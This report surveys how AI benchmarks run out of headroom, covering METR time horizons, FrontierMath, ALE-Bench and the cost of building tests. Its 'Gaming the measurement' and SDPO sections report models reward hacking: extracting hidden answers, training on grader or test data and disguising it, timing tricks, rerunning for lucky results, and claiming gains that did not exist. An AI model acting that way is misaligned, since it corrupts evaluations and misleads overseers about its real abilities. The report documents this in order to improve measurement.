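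Some future gains will come from preparing for this kind of test. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several harnesses built to raise PostTrainBench scores, and generates practice tasks for training models to do such work. This preparation may produce better engineers, or agents that are good mainly at ten-hour jobs on small models.

Larger jobs are expensive to test. OpenRSI, a project that scores agents against the human training recipe they start from, has previewed a task that takes 20,864 GPU-hours per run. At the rental prices Rank and colleagues assume, each run would cost $52,000 to $63,000, compared with at most about $30 for one PostTrainBench run.

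### Contests and capped scales

AlgoTune applies open-ended scoring to algorithms. It measures speedups of numerical programs relative to existing library code, as a ratio with no upper limit. However, beating a library function is easier than beating an expert who has spent a day on the same function. Rank and colleagues describe the speedups so far as moderate and note that they involved no new algorithms.

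*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) uses 40 problems from contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese company. One problem is to find a short delivery route that visits each pickup point before its drop-off. Contestants can't find the best possible route, so they keep improving their programs, for about four hours in short contests and one to two weeks in long ones. Around 1,000 people enter a typical contest, so ALE-Bench has a much larger human baseline than RE-Bench.

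ALE-Bench's raw scores, such as the length of a route, can keep improving after AI systems surpass the strongest experts, which is why Imajuku and colleagues say the benchmark will remain useful. But their main measure, called performance, is based on a system's rank among the human contestants. If the best human route is 10,000 units long, systems that find routes of 9,900 and 9,000 units both rank first and get the same performance. Measuring headroom above the best people therefore requires the raw scores.

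In mid-2025, o4-mini was the best of the four models that had four hours to refine their programs. It averaged 1,520, compared with a human average of 1,260, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 3,500. That put it in the top 22% of contestants. AtCoder's own rating put it in the top 12%, but that rating rises with excellent results and doesn't fall with poor ones, and o4-mini's results were uneven. It reached a performance of 1,600 on 32.5% of the problems, while people with similar ratings did so on 56.2%. It also wrote more than 100 programs per problem, far more than a person could. Models several generations newer are now available, so these scores are weak evidence of the current gap between models and people.

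*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) presents 156 computer-science problems with no known best solution. A trivial solution scores 0 and a human expert's scores 100. In one problem, a program must find a hidden ordering of 1,000 numbers by submitting guesses and learning how many positions are right. The trivial solution needs about 10,000 guesses and the expert's about 6,000, so a program that needs 8,000 scores 50.

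A program that needed only 5,000 guesses would score 125 by the same formula, but FrontierCS usually caps scores at 100, even though its problems are open-ended. One exception is a problem that asks for the smallest square that can hold a given number of unit squares. Mang and colleagues set the human solution at 95 points there to leave room above it. For eleven unit squares, the obvious container has sides of 4, the best known has sides of 3.877, and no container can have sides shorter than √11, about 3.317. A new record of 3.8 would be a notable result in geometry, but it would score about 95.8, less than one point above the human solution.

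When models catch up with the experts, Mang and colleagues plan to tighten the time limits, use harder data or replace the human solutions with better ones. These changes can restore headroom each time, but a score of 80 against a new reference will not mean the same as 80 against the old one.

In December 2025, the best models scored about 29 on both the algorithmic and the research problems, while human experts scored 95 on the algorithmic ones. The gap was partly by design, because reviewers accepted an algorithmic problem only if the human solution was significantly better than the best model's, a rule similar to the filter for Humanity's Last Exam. The models also had to submit a program without running it first. On a problem about packing shapes, adding one sentence of advice on how to store the grid raised GPT-5's typical score from between 20 and 70 to between 80 and 85.

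### Gaming the measurement

When scores have no upper limit, one false result can outweigh all the others, whereas cheating on an ordinary exam can earn at most full marks. Suppose nine runs make a program 4 times faster and the tenth uses a trick that makes it appear 1,000 times faster. The average speedup is almost 104 times. Averaging the logarithms reduces it to about 7 times, which is still nearly double the speedup in the nine legitimate runs.

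METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. On its software tasks, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Mythos Preview found two new exploits in Anthropic's suite. In the training task, it moved all the real work into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured only a lookup. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the invalid runs, and people checked every run that set a top score.

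Chance can inflate a score without any trick in the code. While Anthropic was using Mythos Preview for ordinary optimisation work, the model ran about 160 further experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky timing. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the program's stable median was about 7.58. If timings follow a normal distribution, the fastest of 160 timings of an unchanged program will be about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. Designers can prevent this by timing the final program several times themselves and using the median.

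PostTrainBench forbids agents from training on the target test or submitting a model that somebody else already post-trained. An AI judge looks for violations. It flagged Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent, in 12 of 84 runs. In one of those runs, the agent had copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed repeatedly to train a working model and then submitted the official post-trained one.

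A flagged run gets the base model's score, which is 0 on the normalised scale, but this is a weak deterrent. If honest training covers 36% of the gap and undetected cheating covers all of it, cheating gives a higher expected score unless the judge catches at least 64% of cases. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can miss violations and flag honest runs, so the most impressive scores on the benchmark deserve the closest inspection. In other runs, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which beat Google's version on BFCL, repeatedly trained on BFCL's test questions because the file that contains them is labelled "train".

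### Rediscovering a training method

All these tasks specify what to improve and give the agent a quick way to measure progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, objects that such narrow, checkable tasks leave out much of what researchers do. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test that keeps the numerical score but requires a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the results.

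Epoch AI chose a recent paper by human researchers that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave each model a strong older method as a baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, but no internet access, and asked it to invent something better. The score was the improvement of the model's method over the baseline, as a percentage of SDPO's improvement. This is the normalised score again, with a published discovery as the reference, so a model that invented a better method than SDPO would score above 100%.

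Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable's method did not improve performance, although Fable claimed it had.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result, and both noted in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up contained only a passing mention of them, and Sol's contained none. The automatic score alone would have been misleading, so researchers had to examine each method to find out how much of the gain was real.

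A single paper is a small sample, and other discoveries may be easier or harder to make. The test also goes out of date quickly. By the time Epoch AI finished its report, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had come out, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO, and it searched the starting code for that name. Its score still fell short of the paper's, so the scale had headroom left, but the test no longer measured invention. To test each new generation of models, Epoch AI will need a discovery too recent to be in their training data.

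A low score on this test can come from trouble implementing an idea as well as from failure to think of one. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 could not match the published result even after Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

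## Tasks longer than human testers can complete: METR's time horizon

Scores on open-ended engineering tasks become hard to interpret once they pass the highest human reference point, because nobody knows how long a person would need to get as far. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, instead measures tasks by how long they take human experts. A system's time horizon is the task length at which a statistical model predicts that the system will succeed half the time. This scale has no upper limit, so it can in principle register any improvement, provided that somebody can find long enough tasks and determine how long they would take human experts.

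### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours, the square root of 2 × 8. Each AI system attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

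METR assumes that the probability of success, p, falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the system's time horizon, and β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls off. When t equals h, p is one half. Plotting p against the logarithm of t gives an S-shaped logistic curve. METR fits h and β to the system's passes and failures.

Suppose a system passes 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, then 1 to 1, then 1 to 4. Every fourfold increase in length divides the odds by four, so β is 1. The 50% time horizon is four hours, and the 80% time horizon is one hour.

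A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The system's chance of success can also be far from 50% on a particular four-hour task. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of them, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

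A long task must have steps that depend on one another, as in debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault. Designers can't create one by combining separate short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

The scale's lack of an upper limit also makes it seem more informative about the best people than it is. METR's testers are skilled, but they start each task without background knowledge of it, like the new hires or freelancers METR compares them to. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. A task that no person could ever finish has no length on this scale, so the horizon can't measure the kind of achievement that FrontierMath: Open Problems tests for.

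### Why the suite needs failures

To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs some tasks that the system can do and some that it can't. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this as bracketing the system's capabilities. If the system fails too few of the long tasks, the estimate depends on extending the fitted curve past the data.

Suppose a stronger system passes 80% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, and the suite contains nothing longer. Three slopes that fit this result give very different time horizons.

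| Slope β | Predicted success on 4-hour tasks | Predicted success on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 80% | 32 hours |
| 1 | 94% | 80% | 64 hours |
| 0.5 | 89% | 80% | 256 hours |

Results on the shorter tasks should show which slope is right, but the predicted success rates there are close together. With 30 four-hour tasks, the difference between 94% and 89% is only one or two tasks, yet it changes the horizon by a factor of four.

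### How the suite ran out

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind that result had taken human contractors eight hours or less. By late 2025, only a few of those tasks were informative about the leading models. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and argued that a model's horizon would rise noticeably if it got one or two more of them right. It suggested that a developer could achieve this by training the model on machine-learning and cybersecurity problems.

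METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, one fewer than in the old suite. METR used estimates of how long the other 26 would take, so all the added headroom came from tasks without a measured human completion time.

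The new tasks narrowed the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon went from 4.8 hours (95% interval 1.8 to 21) to 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12). The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR had also changed its harness, but that made little difference, and METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks are in the suite.

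The extra headroom lasted a few weeks. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February and estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is nearly 16 months of progress at a doubling every 131 days. Opus 4.6's true horizon could have matched the trend's prediction for a model released anywhere from about five months earlier to ten months later. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, called the suite nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Cotra had predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that forecast much too conservative. It was still impossible to say whether progress had sped up, because the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact, as Understanding AI pointed out.

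On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The time-horizon scale has no upper limit, but METR warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite.

A related suite of 37 task sets, which estimates how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, is also losing headroom. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, compared with four that GPT-5.5 had saturated, and that a logistic curve now fits the results less well.

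### What twelve hours depends on

In March 2026, METR examined how much its estimates depended on its choices in the analysis by trying other reasonable ones. It had just corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, and the correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks whose content is public | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes |
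| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Use a different curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10% to 15% |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Leading models fall by perhaps 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes lowers its horizon. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on them make the fitted curve shallower. As in the example with three slopes, a shallower curve reaches 50% later, so Opus 4.6's mistakes on easy tasks accounted for part of its long horizon.

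The drop in the first row came almost entirely from the suite's few RE-Bench tasks, which are all public and on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thought the scores looked legitimate because the model was also strong on similar optimisation work elsewhere. METR took the drop as an illustration of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. All these changes generally leave the estimates inside METR's published intervals, partly because the intervals are wide.

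Errors in the task lengths are the most awkward problem, because they will get worse as tasks get longer. METR compared its estimates with later measurements and found that 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 16 hours might therefore take four hours or 64. The lengths of the longest tasks are also likely to be overestimated, because a task can rank among the longest either by being long or by having its length overestimated. This would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

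Other errors have the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful times, and people who give up have often spent longer than those who succeed. Suppose two people finish a task in six and eight hours and a third gives up after 12. METR's method gives a length of 6.9 hours. Counting the third person as if they had finished at 12 hours, which is generous to them, gives 8.3 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in November and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

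Differences between testers have a larger effect. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between testers would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Errors in estimated task length affect doubling times less than the horizons themselves, because doubling times depend only on ratios. If one model has a horizon of four hours and another, released a year later, has 16, the horizon has doubled twice in a year. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, the horizons are two and eight hours, which is still two doublings. But an error that grows with task length changes the doubling time. If the four-hour figure is right but the 16-hour tasks actually take eight, the horizon has doubled only once.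 ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error of this kind, since METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger testers. That would make the hard tasks look too short and progress look too slow. Overestimating the length of the longest tasks would make progress look too fast.

### Is a tenfold jump always the same size?

The logistic model also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on the results of 26 AI systems. They allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve to fit the data, and their model predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's.

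In the reanalysis, task difficulty rises steadily with the time humans need over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. So a model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. Correcting for this mainly changes the estimates for models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the reanalysis gives little reason to revise the estimate for Opus 4.6.

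No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between task length and difficulty must stay straight beyond that. If AI systems found 30-hour and 300-hour tasks about equally hard, a slight improvement could multiply the horizon by ten. If difficulty rose steeply instead, the horizon could stall while the models kept improving. A suite with longer tasks would need its own check of the relationship, which would require reasonably accurate lengths for the new tasks.

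In some fields, how long a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian recount that when METR tried the method on questions about videos, it found little correlation between how long a question took people and how often AI systems got it right. A time horizon calculated from such tasks would mean little, however long the tasks were.

### The update of November 2026

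METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new results for public models on 20 November 2026. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main results: GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

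These figures agree fairly well with the earlier ones. Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. In that time, a 12-hour time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow to about 46 hours, close to a 40-hour week. But the interval around the 12-hour figure is wide enough that a result of 20 or 200 hours would also have fit.

Measuring the new lengths directly would take years of skilled work. METR has typically collected about four human attempts per task. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, so 31 such tasks would take nearly 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one person working full-time. The same number of 400-hour tasks would take 25 years, even if nobody gives up. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* wrote that the existing, incomplete set of human times had already taken several researcher-years.

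Designers could measure difficulty by something other than unaided human time. The forum post *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* suggests recording several properties of each task, including what it costs people and AI systems together to complete it. People who use AI can finish tasks that would otherwise take them months, so this cost may be easier to measure than unaided time. But it is likely to fall as AI improves. A task that cost $10,000 in 2025 might cost $500 a year later, so designers would have to keep the permitted AI systems the same, or they would mistake improvements in the tools for a drop in the task's difficulty.

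### Designing evaluations and judging philosophy

The update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluation designs useful, but also that METR rated the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These verdicts are hard to reconcile, but they can both be true if the bar was lower than what a researcher would want to use. Either way, the models had improved on this task within a year and still had room to improve.

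Improvement above the bar is harder to measure than task length in hours. Unless METR adds higher grades, a model clearly above the bar and a much better successor could receive the same description. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Checkable tasks and real work

A program can score most tasks in the time-horizon suite, and such tasks may make AI systems look better at ordinary work than they are. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote code that would have passed an automatic check of whether it worked, but that nobody could use without changes because of inadequate tests, poor formatting or low general quality.

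The problem could get worse as tasks get longer, if a larger share of the work becomes hard to check. *Benchmarking Real Work*, another forum post, argues that suites like METR's contain too few hard-to-check tasks and so might overestimate ability on long tasks. It proposes collecting such tasks from engineers' everyday work. Before starting a job, an engineer saves a copy of the project and a rough description of the work. Afterwards, an AI system turns these into a full specification and a set of conditions for a model judge. Because the engineer has just done the work, they can check the judge, or grade an agent's attempt, with far less effort than an outsider would need. The method could also supply measured human times for long tasks, since the engineers would be doing the work anyway.

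OpenAI and Google have published data on how their models perform on work inside the companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these data with METR's scale at an 80% success rate. For the same models, METR's scale implied a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's data did and 41 times as long as Google's did. Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes.

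A gap that large is unlikely to be noise, but its exact size means little. Naam's longer horizons are conversions from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. METR's own suite could not support estimates that long. The choice of 80% also matters, because some of the jobs that employees give an AI system may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If 15% of the jobs were impossible, a system would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible at every length, even a perfect system would have no 80% horizon.

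## What made headroom last and what used it up

The table below compares nine tests. Most of the early scores date from a test's launch, but those for GPQA and METR's time horizon come from models released later.

| Test | Source of difficulty | Grading | Human reference point | Early score | Latest score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Specialist questions that outsiders failed even with web access | Answer key | 81.3% for experts in the field | 59.3% (2024) | 96.3% (September 2026) | About 24 |
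| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Specialist questions that leading models failed | Answer key | None measured | 8.0% (January 2025) | 55.5% (June 2026) | 17 |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended engineering | Measured result, later converted to pass or fail | 24% of expert attempts matched the reference solution | 9.2% of runs passed (late 2024) | 97.4% of runs passed (early 2026) | About 15 |
| METR's time horizon | Length of task | Mostly programs, pass or fail | Working times of hired professionals | 2.3 hours (August 2025) | About a working week (November 2026) | 15 |
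| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Unpublished research-level problems | Program checks the final answer | None measured | 6.3% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Unsolved problems | Verifier | Zero by definition | 0 of 14 (early 2026) | At least 3 of 50, some with human help (August 2026) | About 7 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | Count of actions | Median of the people who finished | 0.5% (March 2026) | 99.9% (September 2026) | 6 |
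| First Proof | Research problems with unpublished solutions | Referees | None measured | 6 of 10 (June 2026) | 9 of 10 (October 2026) | 4 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Unsolved conjectures | Lean proof | Zero by definition | 2 of 68 (1 September 2026) | 17 of 68 settled, inside or outside the test (29 October 2026) | About 2 |

AI systems have reached 90% or more on five of the nine tests. In all five, people had already done the tasks or knew the answers. Humanity's Last Exam also has known answers, but its scores are lower, partly because some of those answers are wrong. RE-Bench's scale had no upper limit until METR set pass marks. The two collections of unsolved problems have the most headroom left, but both are less than a year old, so their headroom hasn't yet lasted longer than GPQA's.

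Among the five tests, newer ones ran out of headroom faster, from about two years for GPQA to four months for First Proof. AI progress has sped up, but selection also contributes to this pattern, because a test launched in March 2026 could have saturated by now only if it did so quickly.

### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked for the causes of saturation in their larger sample of 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which major AI developers use in their own reports. The sample includes GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam but not FrontierMath. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by its standard error. The index equals 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. They classify saturation as high when the index is 0.7 or more.

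On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. But the formula makes it easy for a test to qualify as highly saturated, because it calculates the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n questions. The researchers did this to keep test size from dominating the result.

Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 85%. The ordinary standard error of the gap is 2.3 points, so the difference is statistically significant and the index would be 0.01. But the index calculates the standard error as if the test had only √400, or 20, questions. That raises the standard error to 10.4 points and the index to 0.79, so the test counts as highly saturated even though it can distinguish the two models.

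The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near the ceiling. In the September run of FrontierMath Erdős, one model solved two conjectures and four solved none. That gives an index of 0.78, which counts as highly saturated even though 97% of the test's scale is unused. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index also picks up what they call stagnation. The 29 are therefore benchmarks on which the leading models score close together, whether or not they have mastered the tasks.

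Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% had a high index, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors in the analysis of all the factors together. Larger tests were less saturated, which is partly built into the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

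Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, but the crowdsourced ones were older on average, so the effects of curation and age are hard to separate. The study's examples of expert-designed benchmarks that had lasted included ARC-AGI, but leading models have since saturated its first version.

Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference to saturation, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks had private test data, so the study could have missed a large protective effect. Even if half of the 52 public benchmarks and only one of the eight private ones had been saturated, the difference would not have been statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.06).

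The cases in the table support the finding on privacy better than the finding on experts. Epoch AI kept nearly all of Tier 4 private, yet the benchmark saturated in 14 months, while GPQA lasted longer with public questions. Once a model is capable enough, it can solve problems it hasn't seen. Privacy still helps because it makes a high score easier to believe, as the comparison of withheld and available FrontierMath problems did for OpenAI's models.

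Specialists wrote the questions for GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, Tier 4 and First Proof, so expert authorship can't explain why some of these lasted longer than others, and it didn't prevent Tier 4 from becoming saturated. It seems to matter more whether the experts could already answer their own questions, because that sets the highest level a test can measure.

In a June 2026 summary of the study, Akhtar and colleagues warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable, because officials often can't update them as fast as the tests become outdated. They consider a saturated test with known faults the worst case, because people may conclude that a question about a model's abilities is settled when it isn't.

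### How long will unsolved problems last?

A test made of unsolved problems isn't limited by what its writers know, but AI systems are now solving such problems quickly. Damon Binder used zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical literature, to rank open problems by how often paper titles and abstracts mention them. In December 2026 he compared how many of the top 300 problems people had solved over the previous half-century with how many AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved since May.

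| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Share solved per year | Solved since May 2026 | Share solved per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

The recent total is 95 problems, almost a third of the 300, in about six months. Some of the proofs may be flawed, but Binder points out that the period would still be extraordinary.

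If problems disappear at a constant rate r, the share left after t years is e^(−rt), and half are gone after 0.693/r years. Losing half takes about 14 months at a rate of 60% a year and about 69 years at 1%. The estimate depends on how one reads the data. If a fixed set lost 95 of its 300 problems in exactly six months, half would be gone after about 11 months.

At the same 60% rate, a collection of 68 problems would take about four years to shrink to six, the smallest number that could show a successor to be better in the 40-question example. Doubling the collection to 136 would add only 14 months. FrontierMath Erdős has shrunk much faster, losing a quarter of its conjectures between 1 September and 29 October. At that pace, half would be gone in less than five months.

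A constant rate is only a convenient assumption, however. The rate can drop because the easier problems are solved first. Suppose half of a collection is solved at a rate of 120% a year and the other half is beyond current methods. The overall rate starts at 60%, but after a year most of the easier half has been solved and the rate is down to 28%, even if the AI systems haven't changed.

OpenAI's release of 6 October, a large part of the recent surge, may have had this effect. It contained 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given its model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is 9% of the problems, or about 6% counting only full solutions. Results on a large batch of problems within the model's reach came out on one day, and the roughly 3,600 other problems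 may be harder.

More computation or a better model may also overcome the failures. OpenAI says the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service, so there is plenty of room to use more on the failures.

New results can also speed up later ones. Leech and colleagues describe a proof in the release that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Errors spread in the same way. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A test that counted each manuscript as a separate success would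 have lost three points at once. Because 14 other proofs needed repairs, the count of 372 was still provisional.

Problems that call for a general argument don't seem to be safer than others. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%, though Dan Romik had expected AI breakthroughs to be mostly counterexamples and rare objects. Binder finds a similar share among the AI solutions in the top 300, slightly below the share among problems that people solved over the previous decade.

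A test designer can keep a known answer secret but can't stop other people from solving an open problem and publishing the solution, which makes the problem unusable in every future test. TechSpot reports that a committee of mathematicians asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. OpenAI refused, saying it needs to keep evaluating those models.

### New problems for old

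Mathematicians keep posing new problems as well. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a website that tracks changes to Bloom's list, shows that the share of resolved problems rose from 35.5% to 47.2% between September 2025 and October 2026. But the list grew by 229 entries, so the number of unresolved problems rose from 640 to 645. The site records 28 existing problems newly marked as resolved in January 2026 but only three in June.

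The total number of problems matters less than how many make good test items. Under the ten-year condition for FrontierMath: Open Problems, for example, a problem posed in 2026 can't qualify until 2036. By then, problems with a long history of failed human attempts may be rare, because anyone can try an AI system on a problem as soon as someone poses it.

First Proof draws on a different source of problems, its contributors' current research. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of the February problems had been open for years before the contributors solved them. This source lasts only as long as mathematicians keep solving hard problems without AI and withhold their solutions long enough to use the problems in a test.

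### The people who write the questions

Esposito and Zhang argue that expert judgment is the scarcest resource for making a hard test. As AI systems improve, designers need harder and harder items, which fewer and fewer people can write, and training more writers takes years. Ten thousand ordinary evaluators can't replace a hundred outstanding ones, because most of the items the ordinary evaluators wrote would be too easy. Esposito and Zhang call this problem the benchmark ceiling.

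In their model, the cost of an item grows at an increasing rate as the item gets harder, which they assume rather than measure. Their supporting evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation and so has an interest in the claim. Its data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

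These figures suggest that demanding work is scarce, but they are little help in predicting how costs will rise as AI becomes more capable. For someone who normally earns $100 an hour, 28 points is $28 an hour, which would not make a test unaffordable. The shortage of people and the time they need probably limit tests more than their pay does.

Checking questions can take more work than writing them. The FrontierMath audit found faults in 42% of the problems, although specialists had written and reviewed them. Esposito and Zhang note that in the hardest areas the right answer is often disputed, and several experts may have to deliberate to settle it. Making questions harder can therefore make the answer key less reliable.

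Computers do some of the checking, but that costs money too. Binder estimates an average computing cost of $110 for solving each of nine problems, excluding extreme cases, and $940 for writing each of 49 solutions in Lean. These estimates are highly uncertain and cover different problems, but they suggest that checking a solution formally can cost more than finding it.

Esposito and Zhang also expect companies to spend too little on tests, because everyone benefits from a good test but the organisation that builds it pays the whole cost. They propose public funding, independent management and secret questions, with full openness about how the test works. FrontierMath shows why the source of the money matters. Epoch AI says payments to mathematicians are the main cost of its Open Problems, and the verifier sales that help cover it have so far all been to OpenAI, whose models take the test.

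Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI are less worried about cost. Adamczewski argued on Epoch's podcast that knowing what AI systems can do becomes more valuable as they become more powerful, so spending on tests can rise too. Burnham suggested judging test budgets as a share of AI companies' revenue. Much of the work can also be done in parallel, since many mathematicians can each contribute a problem. But people still have to review every problem, which limits the pace.

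### Can AI help build the tests?

Adamczewski guessed, with little confidence, that AI doubles the speed of his own work on benchmarks. Burnham found AI less useful for choosing unsolved problems that are interesting, hard and checkable by a program. Finding such problems was a bigger obstacle for Open Problems than writing the software.

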